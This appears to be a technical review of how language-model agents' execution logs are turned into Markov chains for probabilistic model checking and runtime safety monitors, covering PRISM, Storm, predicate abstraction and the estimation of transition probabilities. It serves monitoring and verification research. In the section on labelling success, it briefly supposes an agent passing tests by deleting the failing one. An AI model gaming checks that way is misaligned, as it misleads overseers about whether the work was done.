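# Probabilistic model checking of language-model agents from their execution logs

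## Agent logs, Markov chains and model checkers

Probabilistic model checking is a method for calculating how likely a system that behaves partly at random is to reach a given outcome. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, list noisy sensors, ageing hardware and randomised network protocols among the kinds of uncertainty the method handles. Since 2025, a few research groups have applied it to language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model carries out a task by choosing software tools, calling them and reading the results. Each run of such an agent leaves a log. The researchers reduce each logged moment to a few true-or-false facts, count how often one combination of facts follows another, and pass the resulting table of probabilities to a program called a model checker. The model checker then calculates figures such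 as the chance that the agent finishes within twenty steps, or the chance that it ever does something its operators have marked as unsafe.

### What a run leaves in the log

A run starts with an instruction, such as to fix a bug or refund a customer. The language model reads it, usually writes out some reasoning, and issues a tool call, such as a search of the code base. The tool returns a result, which the model reads before choosing the next call. This repeats until the agent succeeds, fails permanently, or runs out of steps or time. A full log contains the messages to and from the model, each tool call with its arguments and result, snapshots of the environment (which files exist, whether the tests pass), and the final outcome. The recorded sequence of one run is called its trace.

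*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) uses the bug-fixing agent RepairAgent as an example. RepairAgent has 14 tools, including one for searching code and one for writing a fix. Its runs move through stages of understanding the bug, collecting information and trying a fix, and they end in success or failure. Koohestani's monitoring code sits between the agent and its tools, and at every tool call it records the state before, the action and the state after.

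*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which presents the program TraceToChain, treats a run as a sequence of steps followed by one label, success or failure. A run cut short by a time limit has no label, so it is evidence of how the agent moves between intermediate states but not of how it finishes.

Repeated runs of the same task also produce different traces. *Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gives three reasons: the language model samples its output at random, its accumulated memory and prompt history affect its later choices, and the environment does not always respond the same way. The useful questions about an agent are therefore mostly about probabilities. Koohestani argues that developers should ask how likely the system is to fail within a given time or budget, rather than whether it will fail.

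### What a pass rate leaves open

Developers mostly summarise an agent by its pass rate, the share of benchmark tasks that it completes. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives the example of a financial-technology company about to release a refund agent that succeeds on 72% of first attempts at τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The company's engineers want to know how much a larger step budget would help and how a fallback search tool would change the overall result, but they can't work out either from the pass rate alone. The same performance can also look very different depending on the measure. If attempts succeed independently and with equal probability, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 99.8%, while the chance that all five succeed is 19%. Benchmark authors use both measures, calling the first pass@k and the second pass^k.

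A pass rate describes a run from its start, but an operator often has to make decisions partway through. Wang and Sun give the example of a household robot that must not switch on a microwave with a metal fork inside. In their model, the chance of this happening is 4% at the start of the task and 34% once the fork is in the microwave. An operator who tolerates a 5% risk would leave the robot alone at the start and step in once the fork is inside, before the robot switches the microwave on.

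### Chains, choices and queries

A discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC) lets us answer all of these questions from one table of probabilities. It has a finite set of states and, for each pair of states, a fixed probability of moving from one to the other in one step. The probabilities out of each state add up to 1. An absorbing state is one that the chain never leaves, and models of agents normally have two of them, final success and final failure.

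A simple Markov chain for an agent has three states: working, succeeded and failed. At each step, a working agent keeps working with probability 0.7, succeeds with probability 0.2 and fails with probability 0.1. The other two states are absorbing. If x is the probability that a working agent eventually succeeds, then x = 0.2 + 0.7x, because the agent either succeeds at the next step or keeps working and again has probability x of eventually succeeding. Solving gives x = 2/3. This is a reachability probability, the probability that a run ever enters a given set of states. The step-bounded reliability, the probability of success within d steps, is 2/3 × (1 − 0.7^d), or about 65% for ten steps.

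A slower agent might keep working with probability 0.97 at each step, succeed with probability 0.02 and fail with probability 0.01. Without a step limit, it too would succeed in two-thirds of its runs, so a benchmark with no limit would score the two agents equally. However, only about 18% of the slower agent's runs would succeed within ten steps.

An engineer can study a change in one step of the agent's work by changing one row of the table. Suppose a fallback tool turned half of the first agent's failures into further work. The agent's row would then read 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05, and its eventual success rate would rise from 67% to 80%. We assume here that the new tool leaves every other probability unchanged, which only new runs can confirm.

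All of this depends on the Markov property, the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and not on how the agent got there. If a coding agent's state is just "tests fail", the chain assigns the same next-state probabilities after its first bad patch as after its ninth, although by the ninth the agent may well be repeating itself.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain with choices. Each state has one or more available actions, and the chosen action determines the probabilities of the next state. In Koohestani's example, the action is to run a test suite, after which the tests pass, fail or time out. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and applying one policy throughout turns the MDP into a Markov chain. Volk and colleagues define a Markov chain as an MDP with one choice per state.

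The probabilities in a Markov chain fitted to logs reflect the agent's own habits of choice, whereas queries on a Markov decision process usually compute the highest or lowest probability over all policies. A maximum success probability of 90% is therefore what the best policy would achieve, and the agent in the logs may do much worse.

Users put their questions in a formal language, commonly probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Its simplest formulas are labels on states, such as "tests pass", which the user can combine with "and" and "not". Temporal operators then describe paths through the states:

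- `X` means at the next step, and `U` means until.
- `F` means eventually, and `G` means always.
- A bound limits the number of steps, so that `F<=20` means within twenty steps.

The operator `P` refers to the probability that a path satisfies a property. Wang and Sun's condition for the fork, `P<=0.05 [ F unsafe ]`, holds if the probability of reaching the unsafe state is at most 5%. The variant `P=? [ F<=20 success ]` computes the step-bounded reliability, which is the probability of reaching success within twenty steps. Most safety rules for agents instead use linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas are true or false of a single sequence of events. A typical LTL rule is "No data access without authentication". LTL formulas can't specify a tolerated level of risk, though model checkers can also compute the probability that a random system satisfies one.

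### What PRISM and Storm compute

PRISM and Storm are established probabilistic model checkers that take a model and a property as input. The user either describes the model in a modelling language, such as PRISM's own, or supplies a table of transitions with labels on the states. The program then sets up and solves equations like x = 0.2 + 0.7x for all the states relevant to the property. It returns yes or no if the property contains a threshold, and otherwise returns the probability. For an MDP, it can also return the policy that attains the maximum.

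Users can assign a numerical weight to each action and ask for the expected total. Koohestani suggests doing this for the number of cycles a repair agent needs, since a very high value points to an agent stuck in a loop. For the three-state chain above, the expected number of steps to an ending is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Storm also has methods for models whose transition probabilities are ranges instead of single numbers, and for models whose true state is only partly visible.

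The calculation doesn't sample runs, and its answer is exact for the model that the user supplied, up to numerical error, or "up to some precision guarantee", as Volk and colleagues put it. Size is not much of an obstacle for these models either. A children's board game used as an example in the Storm tutorial has around 22,500 states, while Wang and Sun's fork model has five. The number of states depends on how finely engineers divide up the logged moments, so a run of five hundred steps doesn't need a larger chain than a run of ten.

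The board game's players throw a six-sided die, so the modeller can assign each face a probability of one-sixth without watching anybody play. An agent's probabilities have to be estimated from its runs. In the fork model, Wang and Sun used sampled runs to estimate the probability of one of the moves out of the starting state as 31/184. This ratio would be different with other tasks, another language model or other facts recorded in the log, and PRISM would process the new ratio just as precisely.

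Model checkers verify the model a user supplies, regardless of how it was built. The open question in this line of work is whether that model matches the agent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* notes that its fitted chain leaves out hidden states of the agent and the environment, and that its outputs are meaningful only when the choice of states and the statistical tests of fit support them.

In practice the work has six steps. Engineers first log a set of runs on tasks that resemble those the agent will meet. They abstract each logged moment into a state by choosing predicates, which are true-or-false statements such as "tests pass", and noting which of them hold (three predicates give at most eight states). They count the moves between states, usually add a small constant to the counts so that plausible moves missing from the logs do not get a probability of zero, and divide by the totals to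 get probabilities. They check the properties they care about in PRISM or Storm, then test the chain against runs not used to build it. Finally, they act on the results, perhaps by holding back a release, changing a tool, or installing a runtime monitor that intervenes in live runs when the computed risk passes a threshold. Not every system covers all six steps. Koohestani's AgentGuard has four components, which cover logging and abstracting, counting, checking, and acting. It repeats the cycle while the agent works, but no component tests how well the chain fits the runs.

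### From Cheung's model to the agent papers

The mathematics is much older than language-model agents. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* credits the theory of absorbing chains to Kemeny and Snell, and its use in software reliability to Cheung, who modelled the reliability of a whole program as a Markov chain in 1980. The agent papers begin with Pro2Guard, now called ProbGuard, which Wang and Sun first posted in August 2025. It learns a Markov chain from traces and intervenes when the predicted risk is too high. Koohestani's AgentGuard, from September, continually updates a Markov decision process (MDP). TriCEGAR, from January 2026, also learns a Markov model from traces. TraceToChain added goodness-of-fit tests and uncertainty intervals in April, and ATLAS and *Automata from Agent Traces* followed in August.

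The literature on probabilistic model checking of agents is still small. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on how to specify, verify and enforce the safety of agents' plans. It classes 14 as based on temporal logic, 14 on heuristics or mixed methods, and only one, ProbGuard, on probabilistic models. It calls this a significant gap, given how random agents' behavior is.

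They also rate the evidence from that one study as Very Low, the bottom grade on a four-level scale from medicine, which means that a reported figure is likely to differ substantially from the true one. Seven of the nine main claims they grade are rated equally low, so the rating reflects the youth of the whole field as much as it reflects on ProbGuard. The evidence is still narrow, because Wang and Sun tested household robots and autonomous vehicles but left out coding agents and personal assistants, whose benchmarks they say contain less randomness.

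The count of one is too low. A single reviewer selected the studies from a search that ran from 20 to 29 May 2026. Dantas and colleagues later repeated the search to check the selection and found that it had missed eleven eligible papers, including AgentGuard. TriCEGAR and TraceToChain had also appeared before the search closed, but neither is among the 38. Adding AgentGuard, TriCEGAR and TraceToChain raises the count to only four.

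In an appendix, Dantas and colleagues write that no included study applies PRISM-style PCTL model checking to agent plans. But ProbGuard is an included study, and Wang and Sun report that they learned a chain from traces, stated the safety requirement in PCTL and evaluated it with PRISM. Dantas and colleagues then propose this combination as a future extension of ProbGuard. They describe ProbGuard correctly elsewhere in the survey. In one passage they write that it relies on PCTL to bound the probability of unsafe states, and in another they name ProbGuard and AgentGuard as the existing work on probabilistic model checking of agent plans.

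The survey defines a plan as any finite sequence of tool actions, each with the state that precedes it, so a logged run counts as a plan. The remark could be defended if "plan" meant a list of actions that the agent writes out before it acts, since ProbGuard evaluates runs in progress. *VeriPlan* (2025), a planning assistant for end users by Christine Lee and colleagues, is the included study that does use these tools on plans written in advance. It translates a language model's plan into PRISM's language and checks it with PRISM and with Storm's Python interface. However, its rules are in LTL, and it gives the user either a list of broken rules or a confirmation that the plan is valid, without a probability.

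## Choosing predicates and turning log entries into states

Two logged moments almost never match in every detail, because the files, the messages and the text the agent has read differ. A Markov chain needs states that recur, so engineers have to decide which details to ignore. Once they put two moments into the same state, the model checker gives both the same probability of success, however different the moments were.

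Researchers in formal verification faced this problem before language-model agents existed, in programs whose variables can take too many values to list. Their usual solution is predicate abstraction, which groups a program's states by which predicates hold in them.

### What predicate abstraction guarantees for programs

*Probabilistic Model Checking Modulo Theories* (Wachter, Zhang and Hermanns, 2007) presents PASS, the first practical tool to apply predicate abstraction to probabilistic programs with infinitely many states. The paper's opening example is a loop with a counter i that starts at 0 and a length N that can be any whole number above 2. At each step, the program adds 1 to i with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, it leaves i unchanged and, if i equals N − 1, sets a flag called "bad". The program stops when the flag is set or i reaches N. Because N has no upper limit, the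 number of states is infinite. With the three predicates "i < N − 1", "i = N − 1" and "bad", PASS reduces them to four reachable abstract states.

PASS derives the possible moves between abstract states from the program text, using an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a logical formula about numbers can be true. It lists every move that at least one concrete state could make. The abstract state "i < N − 1" has two possible moves. If i is less than N − 2, the program always stays in that abstract state, and if i is N − 2, it leaves with probability 0.9. PASS keeps both as alternatives, and PRISM then finds the highest probability of reaching "bad" over all ways of choosing between them. The result is 0.1, which is also the exact value for the program.

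Such an answer can be too high but never too low. Wachter and colleagues proved that any upper bound on a probability that holds in the abstract model also holds for the program. They also found that the bound can be useless. For two properties of a file-transfer protocol, PASS returned an upper bound of 1 when they left the file size open, and exact values when they fixed it at 16 chunks.

A language-model agent has no program text from which a solver could derive its next move, so engineers can only count the moves in the logs. The guarantee then fails because the counts omit any move that never occurred in the logs, however likely it is on the next task. It also fails because counting averages over the different moments grouped into one abstract state, whereas PASS keeps them as separate alternatives.

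Suppose the loop has N = 3 and somebody logs a huge number of runs. The values i = 0 and i = 1 both fall under "i < N − 1", but only i = 1 can leave that state, so averaging over them gives a counted probability of leaving of 0.45 per step. The true probability of reaching "bad" within three steps is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. The highest value in PASS's abstract model is 0.099, a correct upper bound. The counted chain gives about 0.070, which is too low, and more runs would not correct it. The same chain does give the correct probability of eventually reaching "bad", exactly 0.1, so whether a set of predicates is good enough depends on the query.

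### Predicates written by experts

In *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of Wang and Sun's Pro2Guard paper, a domain expert defines what counts as unsafe, and the predicates come from that definition. With n predicates there are at most 2^n states. The expert then removes contradictory combinations, such as "a > 0" together with "a < 0", and impossible transitions, such as a crashed car going on to reach its destination.

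Wang and colleagues' main example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The three predicates are "stove on", "agent in kitchen" and "time away has reached the limit". Of the eight combinations, two have the agent in the kitchen with the limit reached, which is impossible if the clock resets when it returns. One of the other six is the unsafe state. They put the probability of moving from "stove off, in kitchen" to "stove on" at 31/184. The earlier version's fork example uses the same ratio, so it is safer to treat the number as an illustration than as a measurement.

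The example also shows how easily experts leave something out. Wang and colleagues point out that the danger grows with every minute the stove is unattended, but their time predicate changes only at the limit. The agent is therefore in the same state, with the same computed risk, after one minute away as after nine. It leaves because it receives another task, such as fetching a package from the porch, but the three predicates also fail to record that a task is waiting. An algorithm that takes its predicates from the definition of the danger will tend to miss facts that predict the danger but are not part of that definition.

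Wang and colleagues treat time more carefully in their models of traffic law. When a light turns green and the road is clear, a separate counter starts, and the car has 100 control cycles, or ten seconds, to begin moving. They combine this counter with the Markov chain after estimating the chain's probabilities, so the extra states do not leave fewer observations for each estimate. But they have to assume that the car behaves the same way throughout the countdown.

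The abstraction took about 200 lines of Python for the household robot and 250 for the car. Computing time is a minor concern. With stored results, a risk check during a run took 13 milliseconds for 8 states, 28 for 16 and under 50 for 32. Data is scarcer, since each new predicate can double the number of states that share the same logs.

### A tree of predicates learned from traces

AgentGuard's developers write the rules that turn log entries into states by hand, and must revise them whenever the agent's tools or memory format change. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) replaces these rules with a decision tree learned from the traces. At every tool call, its code records the tool, its arguments and result, and a snapshot of selected variables. The type of each variable determines its candidate predicates. A number gives thresholds such as "more than five iterations",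 a flag gives "tests pass", and a list of changes gives "the list is not empty". Predicates on free text were still in development.

The program picks the predicate that most reduces uncertainty about which tool the agent will call next. It measures this uncertainty as the entropy H = −Σ p log₂ p, where each p is the fraction of next calls that go to a given tool. A predicate's information gain is the entropy before splitting on it minus the average entropy of the two resulting groups, weighted by group size.

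Suppose a coding agent's log has 16 moments, of which 8 are followed by an edit, 4 by a test run and 4 by a commit. The entropy of the next action is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If "tests pass" is true in the 4 moments before a commit and false in the other 12, the entropy is 0 in the first group and 0.918 bits in the second. The weighted average is 12/16 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, so the gain is 1.5 − 0.689 = 0.811 bits. If "more than five iterations" divides the 16 moments into two groups of 8, each followed by 4 edits, 2 test runs and 2 commits, both groups still have an entropy of 1.5 bits and the gain is zero.

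The program would split on "tests pass" and then repeat the search within each group until no predicate gains more than a set minimum. The groups at the ends of the branches are the abstract states. The program uses each variable only once per branch, so it can divide the iteration count into at most two ranges on a given branch.

The tree can learn to predict the next tool call without anyone labeling outcomes, because every log already contains that call. But the next call can be a poor guide to how the run will end. An agent may respond to a failing test with another edit on its ninth attempt just as on its first, while its chance of ever succeeding falls. The iteration count then has no information gain, so the tree leaves it out. Koohestani and colleagues mention other possible targets in an appendix, including whether the run goes on to violate the property being checked, but their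 prototype uses the next tool call. Developers still have to choose which variables to record.

The name TriCEGAR refers to counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a standard method for repairing a set of predicates that is too coarse. The planned loop has four steps:

1. The model checker finds that a property fails and returns a path through the abstract states as evidence.
2. The program looks for a logged run that follows this path.
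3. If it finds none, it goes to the state where the path departs from the logged runs and splits that state, again by information gain.
4. It rebuilds the model and checks the property again.

A path with no matching run can arise because the chain can join the beginning of one run to the end of another if both pass through the same state. In classical refinement, such a path can be proved impossible from the program text, but here it is only absent from the log and may be a real danger that has not happened yet. Koohestani and colleagues therefore use the comparison to decide where to split, and claim no guarantee for executions outside the log. They had not yet implemented the loop. Their prototype learns the first tree, builds a Markov decision process from it and passes the process to Storm.

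Koohestani and colleagues tested the prototype on synthetic traces of file operations. The 1,000 baseline traces had random lengths and random proportions of reading and writing. Another 1,000 were deliberately made anomalous, with extreme lengths, unbalanced reading and writing, or malformed file paths. The detector multiplies the probabilities of all the transitions in a trace and raises an alarm if the product is unusually low. It found anomalies in length and read-write ratio but raised many false alarms about the ratio. The researchers conclude that some of the abstract states were too general.

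That explanation is plausible. They give "at least one file written" as an example of a predicate the tree might learn, and a state defined this way can't represent the balance of reads and writes over a whole run. The success with long runs is weaker evidence that the states are well chosen, because each further move usually lowers the product, so a very long run would look unusual under almost any chain. The experiment tested only the alarm and didn't compare Storm's probabilities of success and failure with what an agent actually did.

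### Clusters of similar steps

TraceToChain, the program presented in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, forms states by clustering steps instead of using predicates. It represents each step as a vector, which can come from simple rules that record the type of tool, whether the step is a retry and any error code, or from a language model that converts the agent's written reasoning. The program then groups the steps by Ward's method, which starts with every step in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that least increase the spread within clusters when combined.

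The program chooses the number of clusters by computing a silhouette score for each candidate number. The score is high when steps are close to the others in their own cluster and far from those in the nearest other cluster. People can then name the clusters after their most common features, such as "plan", "retry" or "tool call". Success and failure are two absorbing states defined separately from the clusters.

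The procedure needs little expert time, but an exact silhouette score compares every step with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the log's size. A more serious problem is that similar steps can have different futures. A first test run and a tenth may have the same tool type, no retry flag and no error code. Vectors made from written reasoning can cause the opposite problem by separating steps by topic, such as refunds and flight changes, even though the agent is at the same stage of its work. Tidy clusters get a high silhouette score whether or not they help to predict anything. TraceToChain therefore tests the fit of the chain afterwards and rejects a clustering that fails.

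The evidence so far comes from easy cases. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests TraceToChain on seven sets of synthetic traces generated by Markov chains, in which each hidden state produces its own marker with a little noise added. Different markers lie about 1.41 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.08, so almost any clustering method would separate them. The paper reports that TraceToChain found five or six clusters in each set and that the resulting chains predicted held-out traces well. It also says that no single way of mapping traces to states is the correct one, and recommends that engineers report the features and the number of clusters with every estimate.

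### Categories from a language model, states from an algorithm

The features of a step can also depend on its meaning, which simple rules don't capture. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read the logs and propose categories for the agent's actions and for the results, such as "error" or "useful discovery". The model then merges categories that mean the same thing. Finally, it goes through each run and assigns every step one action category and one result category.

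These pairs of categories become labels, and several states can share a label. The Alergia algorithm decides how many states each label has. It first arranges the labelled runs in a tree with a separate node for each distinct history, so "tests fail" after one patch and "tests fail" after three patches start as different nodes. It then merges nodes with the same label if similar steps follow them in similar proportions, and if the same is true of the steps after those. If the agent recovers much less often after the third failed patch than after the first, the two nodes remain separate states. The states can therefore capture the relevant part of the history without anyone writing a predicate for it.

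Alergia needs more data to detect smaller effects of history. It separates two nodes only when the gap between their observed proportions exceeds (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂) × √(½ ln(2/ε)), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of visits and ε is a user-chosen setting. With ε at 0.005, the second factor is 1.73. For example, an agent might recover 50% of the time after one history and 10% after another. With 40 visits to each node, the gap of 0.40 is below the threshold of 0.55, so Alergia merges them. With 100 visits each, the threshold falls to 0.35 and Alergia keeps them separate. With 10 visits each, the threshold is above 1, so Alergia merges the nodes however much their proportions differ.

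Lopez-Miguel and colleagues applied ATLAS to an agent that tests the security of computer systems. They ran it 20 times, for at most 20 turns, on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable virtual machines, and learned a separate Markov chain for each machine. Two of the chains they describe had 57 and 41 states, and they removed or merged states to cut each to seven for human readers. Twenty runs of 20 turns give at most 400 steps, or about seven per state in the larger chain, so its individual transition probabilities are rough estimates.

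They used the chains to guide smaller language models, by tracking the current state during a run and suggesting one next step at a time. They list passing the chains to a model checker as future work. A model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 23 of 60 runs with this help and in 1 of 60 without it. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 17 and 3. The states evidently captured something useful about what to do next, but the experiment did not test whether a success probability computed from the same chains would be accurate.

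Inventing the categories takes a capable language model, though a smaller one can assign them to new steps. Hindsight can also bias the labels, because in the third stage the language model has the complete run as input. It can label an early result "useful" because of what the agent later did with it, and the chain would then seem to predict success from that state better than anybody could at the time. A runtime monitor has only the steps so far and might label the same moment differently. Giving the language model only the run up to the step it is labelling can reduce this risk.

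### One state per last activity

Engineers can also discard nearly all of the history instead of searching for the relevant parts. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the most recent activity. For a tool call, the activity is usually the name of the tool. For other messages, it is an action tag, a command, or the sender's role and the type of content. If an agent searches, edits and searches again, the second search returns it to the "search" state and creates a loop. The model has one state for each different activity, plus a start state.

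On twelve public datasets covering coding, web browsing, customer service and other work, this produced between 7 and 43 states. Construction took at most 110 milliseconds in their timing tests, and there are no settings to tune. But someone has to write the rules for recognising activities in each dataset. For the coding agent SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues grouped 175 raw commands into seven categories, which again relies on an expert's judgement about what matters.

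The resulting models could replay at least 99.7% of the steps in held-out runs. This test is weak by itself, because a model with a single state that permits everything would score 100%. Cho and colleagues also shuffled the order of steps within real runs. Their models rejected at least 99.9% of the shuffled versions on the eight datasets of real runs with outcome labels, so the models do contain information about which activity can follow which.

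States named after activities contain little about how a run is going. A state named after the test tool doesn't record whether the tests passed, unless the rules put the result into the activity's name. It also doesn't record how often the agent has visited that state before. On SWE-smith, another coding dataset, failed runs went through the loop of editing and reading the result 8.4 times on average, and successful runs 5.1 times. To predict failure, Cho and colleagues give such visit counts, together with error rates and message lengths, to a separate classifier. It ranks a random failing run above a random successful one 70% to 94% of the time, depending on the dataset. This is good evidence that the classifier's inputs help predict failure, but not that a model checker would compute an accurate failure probability from the same states.

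The algorithm deletes any move that occurs exactly once in the logs, unless it is the only way out of its state. This removes accidental digressions, but it can also remove a dangerous move that happened only once. Anyone computing the probability of a rare unsafe event should leave this step out.

### Labelling success and failure

Model checking also requires specifying which states count as success, failure or danger, however the intermediate states are produced. PASS includes every expression in the property among its predicates, so each abstract state either satisfies the property's conditions or doesn't. TriCEGAR's tree doesn't guarantee this, because it splits by the next tool call and may put finished and unfinished work into one state. Koohestani and colleagues were still working on connecting properties to the learned states when they wrote.

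The labels come from different sources. TriCEGAR can define success as "tests pass and changes committed", and failure as an exhausted budget or a fatal error. ATLAS attaches "success" or "fail" to the last result of each run. For most of the datasets that Cho and colleagues use for failure prediction, the label comes from the benchmark's own evaluation. Runs in GUI-Odyssey, a collection of recorded tasks on mobile phones, end with an action called COMPLETE or INCOMPLETE, and the outcome label is derived from that action. A classifier can predict the outcome perfectly by reading the last step, so Cho and colleagues left the dataset out of their failure predictions. If an engineer made COMPLETE the success state for an agent that declares its own tasks finished, the model checker would compute how often the agent declares a task finished, which may differ from how often it finishes one.

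Labeling errors carry over into the model checker's results. The three-state agent described earlier succeeds with probability 0.2 and fails with probability 0.1 at each step, so it eventually succeeds 67% of the time. Suppose a quarter of the recorded successes are really failures, perhaps because the agent made the tests pass by deleting the one that failed. The correct probabilities are then 0.15 and 0.15, and the true success rate is 50%. More runs with the same faulty label would make the 67% estimate look more certain without correcting it.

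Ending the chain too early also distorts the result. If "tests pass" is an absorbing success state, the model omits any later edit that breaks the program again. An engineer can avoid this by making only the end of a run absorbing and keeping "tests pass" as an ordinary state.

The modeller must also decide how to classify runs that hit a limit. Suppose an agent with a single working state succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, fails in 20 and runs out of steps in 20. Under TriCEGAR's example definition, the 20 unfinished runs are failures, so the success rate is 60%. TraceToChain leaves them without an outcome, so the eventual success rate is 60/80, or 75%, before smoothing. The 60% figure applies to the step limit used in the logs. The 75% figure is a forecast for runs without a limit, and it assumes that the unfinished runs would have succeeded at the same rate as the finished ones.

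### Judging a set of predicates

Good predicates put two moments in different states when the run is likely to continue differently from each. Engineers can check a state by splitting its logged visits according to a fact that the state leaves out, then comparing what happened afterward. Suppose "tests fail" has 200 visits, and the run eventually succeeds after 100 of them. The model will put the chance of success at about 50%. If the run succeeds after 84 of the 120 visits with few earlier patches (70%), but after only 16 of the 80 visits with many (20%), the state should include the number of patches. Several visits can come from one run, so the difference should also remain when each run is counted only once.

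The same check works for the agent's next activity. Cho and colleagues measured how many bits of uncertainty remain about it, on average, in SWE-agent. The figure was 2.85 bits without any state, 1.07 given the last activity, and 0.69 with a model that used the last several activities. The last activity therefore accounts for most of the predictable structure, but a state that records only that activity still leaves out a good deal of relevant history.

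Each state also has to keep enough data, and this pulls in the other direction. Cho and colleagues ran several older algorithms on the same traces, and the number of states varied enormously:

| Dataset | Last activity | Alergia | k-Tails (k = 2) | RPNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 25 | 35 | 333 | 59,510 |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 25 | 149 | 164 | 382 |
| AgentNet (desktop use) | 25 | 45 | 1,544 | 62,495 |

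The k-Tails algorithm merges two histories only if the same sequences of k further steps can follow both. RPNI is designed to learn from both real and forbidden sequences, and it hardly merges any histories without forbidden examples. It also reached a 120-second limit on SWE-agent and AgentNet. The SWE-agent training set has about 1,600 runs with an average of 87 steps, which gives roughly 5,600 visits per state in the last-activity model, 4,000 in Alergia's, 400 in k-Tails' and two in RPNI's. With so few visits per state, RPNI's model left 4.28 bits of uncertainty about the next activity, more than the 2.85 bits left by ignoring the state.

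An engineer who adds the number of patches to the "tests fail" state should therefore recheck the visit counts. If they have become too small, the engineer may be able to merge other states whose runs end similarly. Cho and colleagues tried a version of this with an algorithm that groups activities by what follows them and how often the runs containing them succeed. Across eight labelled datasets, it raised the score for ranking failing runs above successful ones by an average of 0.044 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The largest gain, 0.143, was on the safety benchmark ATBench. Because such a method uses outcomes to choose the states, engineers have to judge the result on runs that were not used to choose them.

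## Estimating the transition probabilities

Once each logged moment belongs to a state, estimating the probabilities starts with counting. Suppose a team has logged 200 complete runs of a coding agent. Every run starts in the state "no patch" and ends in success or failure, with two other states in between:

| State | Visits | What happened next | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 400 | 200 stayed | 50% |
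| | | 180 went to "patch, tests fail" | 45% |
| | | 20 failed | 5% |
| Patch, tests fail | 400 | 200 stayed | 50% |
| | | 150 went to "tests pass" | 37.5% |
| | | 50 failed | 12.5% |
| Tests pass | 150 | 130 succeeded | 86.7% |
| | | 20 went back to "patch, tests fail" | 13.3% |

There are more visits than runs because the agent can spend several steps in one state. The counts still have to add up. "No patch" has 400 visits because 200 runs started there and the agent stayed there 200 times, and the 20 + 50 + 130 endings total 200, one for each run. If these sums don't match, the code that reads the log has lost or duplicated steps.

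The last column is each count divided by the number of visits. In the resulting chain, the agent eventually succeeds with probability 65%, which matches the share of successes in the log (130 of 200). This match is not evidence that the chain is right, because when all runs are complete and start in the same state, a chain built from raw frequencies always reproduces the logged success rate, even if the states were chosen badly.

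### Moves missing from the log

The agent never went directly from "no patch" to "tests pass" in the 200 runs, but it could easily do so on the next task, since a first patch sometimes works. It also never went directly from "no patch" to success, which is impossible if success requires a patch that passes the tests. The published systems treat these zero counts in three different ways.

TriCEGAR uses raw frequencies, so the model omits any transition that isn't in the log. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that early estimates may be unstable when data is sparse, but prefer a model that contains only observed behavior. They say this suits anomaly detection and checking whether a path has support in the log. Raw frequencies suit forecasting less well, because an accident that hasn't happened yet gets a probability of zero. They also cause a problem in TriCEGAR's anomaly detector, where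 one new transition makes the product of a run's probabilities zero, so the run looks as abnormal as possible even if the transition was harmless.

TraceToChain adds one to the count of every possible outcome of a state. With m intermediate states plus success and failure, there are m + 2 outcomes, so *Measuring the Unmeasurable* estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j as (c_ij + 1) / (c_i + m + 2). Here c_ij is the number of recorded transitions from i to j, and c_i is the total number of recorded transitions from i, including those back to i and those to success or failure. In Bayesian terms, this estimate is the posterior mean under a uniform prior over the possible sets of transition probabilities from i.

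ProbGuard adds imaginary visits only for moves that an expert considers possible. Wang and colleagues estimate the probability of a valid move as

(n_ij + α) / (n_i + k_i × α),

where n_ij and n_i are the same kinds of count as before, k_i is the number of valid moves out of state i, and α is the constant to add, which they set to 1. Every invalid move gets probability zero.

The three rules give these results for "no patch", if the expert rules out only the direct move to success:

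| Next state | Count | Raw frequency | Add one to all five | Add one to the four valid moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 200 | 50.0% | 49.6% | 49.8% |
| Patch, tests fail | 180 | 45.0% | 44.7% | 44.8% |
| Tests pass | 0 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Success | 0 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Failure | 20 | 5.0% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

With 400 visits, the differences are small. ProbGuard's rule is the most sensible of the three here, because it allows for a lucky first patch but gives no probability to an impossible success. But it relies on the expert's list of impossible moves. If the log contains a move on that list, the formula sets its probability to zero but still counts it in n_i, so the state's probabilities add up to less than 1. Engineers should search the log for these moves before applying the rule. Any they find indicate a mistake in the list or in the code that assigns the states.

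### States with few visits

Smoothing matters much more in states that the agent rarely enters. Suppose a chain has five intermediate states, so that each state has seven possible outcomes, and the agent has visited one of these states four times and succeeded immediately afterward each time. The raw frequency of success is 100%, but four visits are too few to justify that estimate. Adding one to the count of every outcome gives 5/11, or 45%, and leaves the other 55% to the six outcomes that never occurred, because the seven added counts outnumber the four real visits.

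Seven outcomes is realistic. In the synthetic tests in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, TraceToChain found five or six clusters, which makes seven or eight outcomes. If an expert could show that only two of the seven were possible, ProbGuard's rule would give 5/6, or 83%. A smaller constant also reduces the distortion. Adding 0.1 to each of the seven counts gives 4.1/4.7, or 87%.

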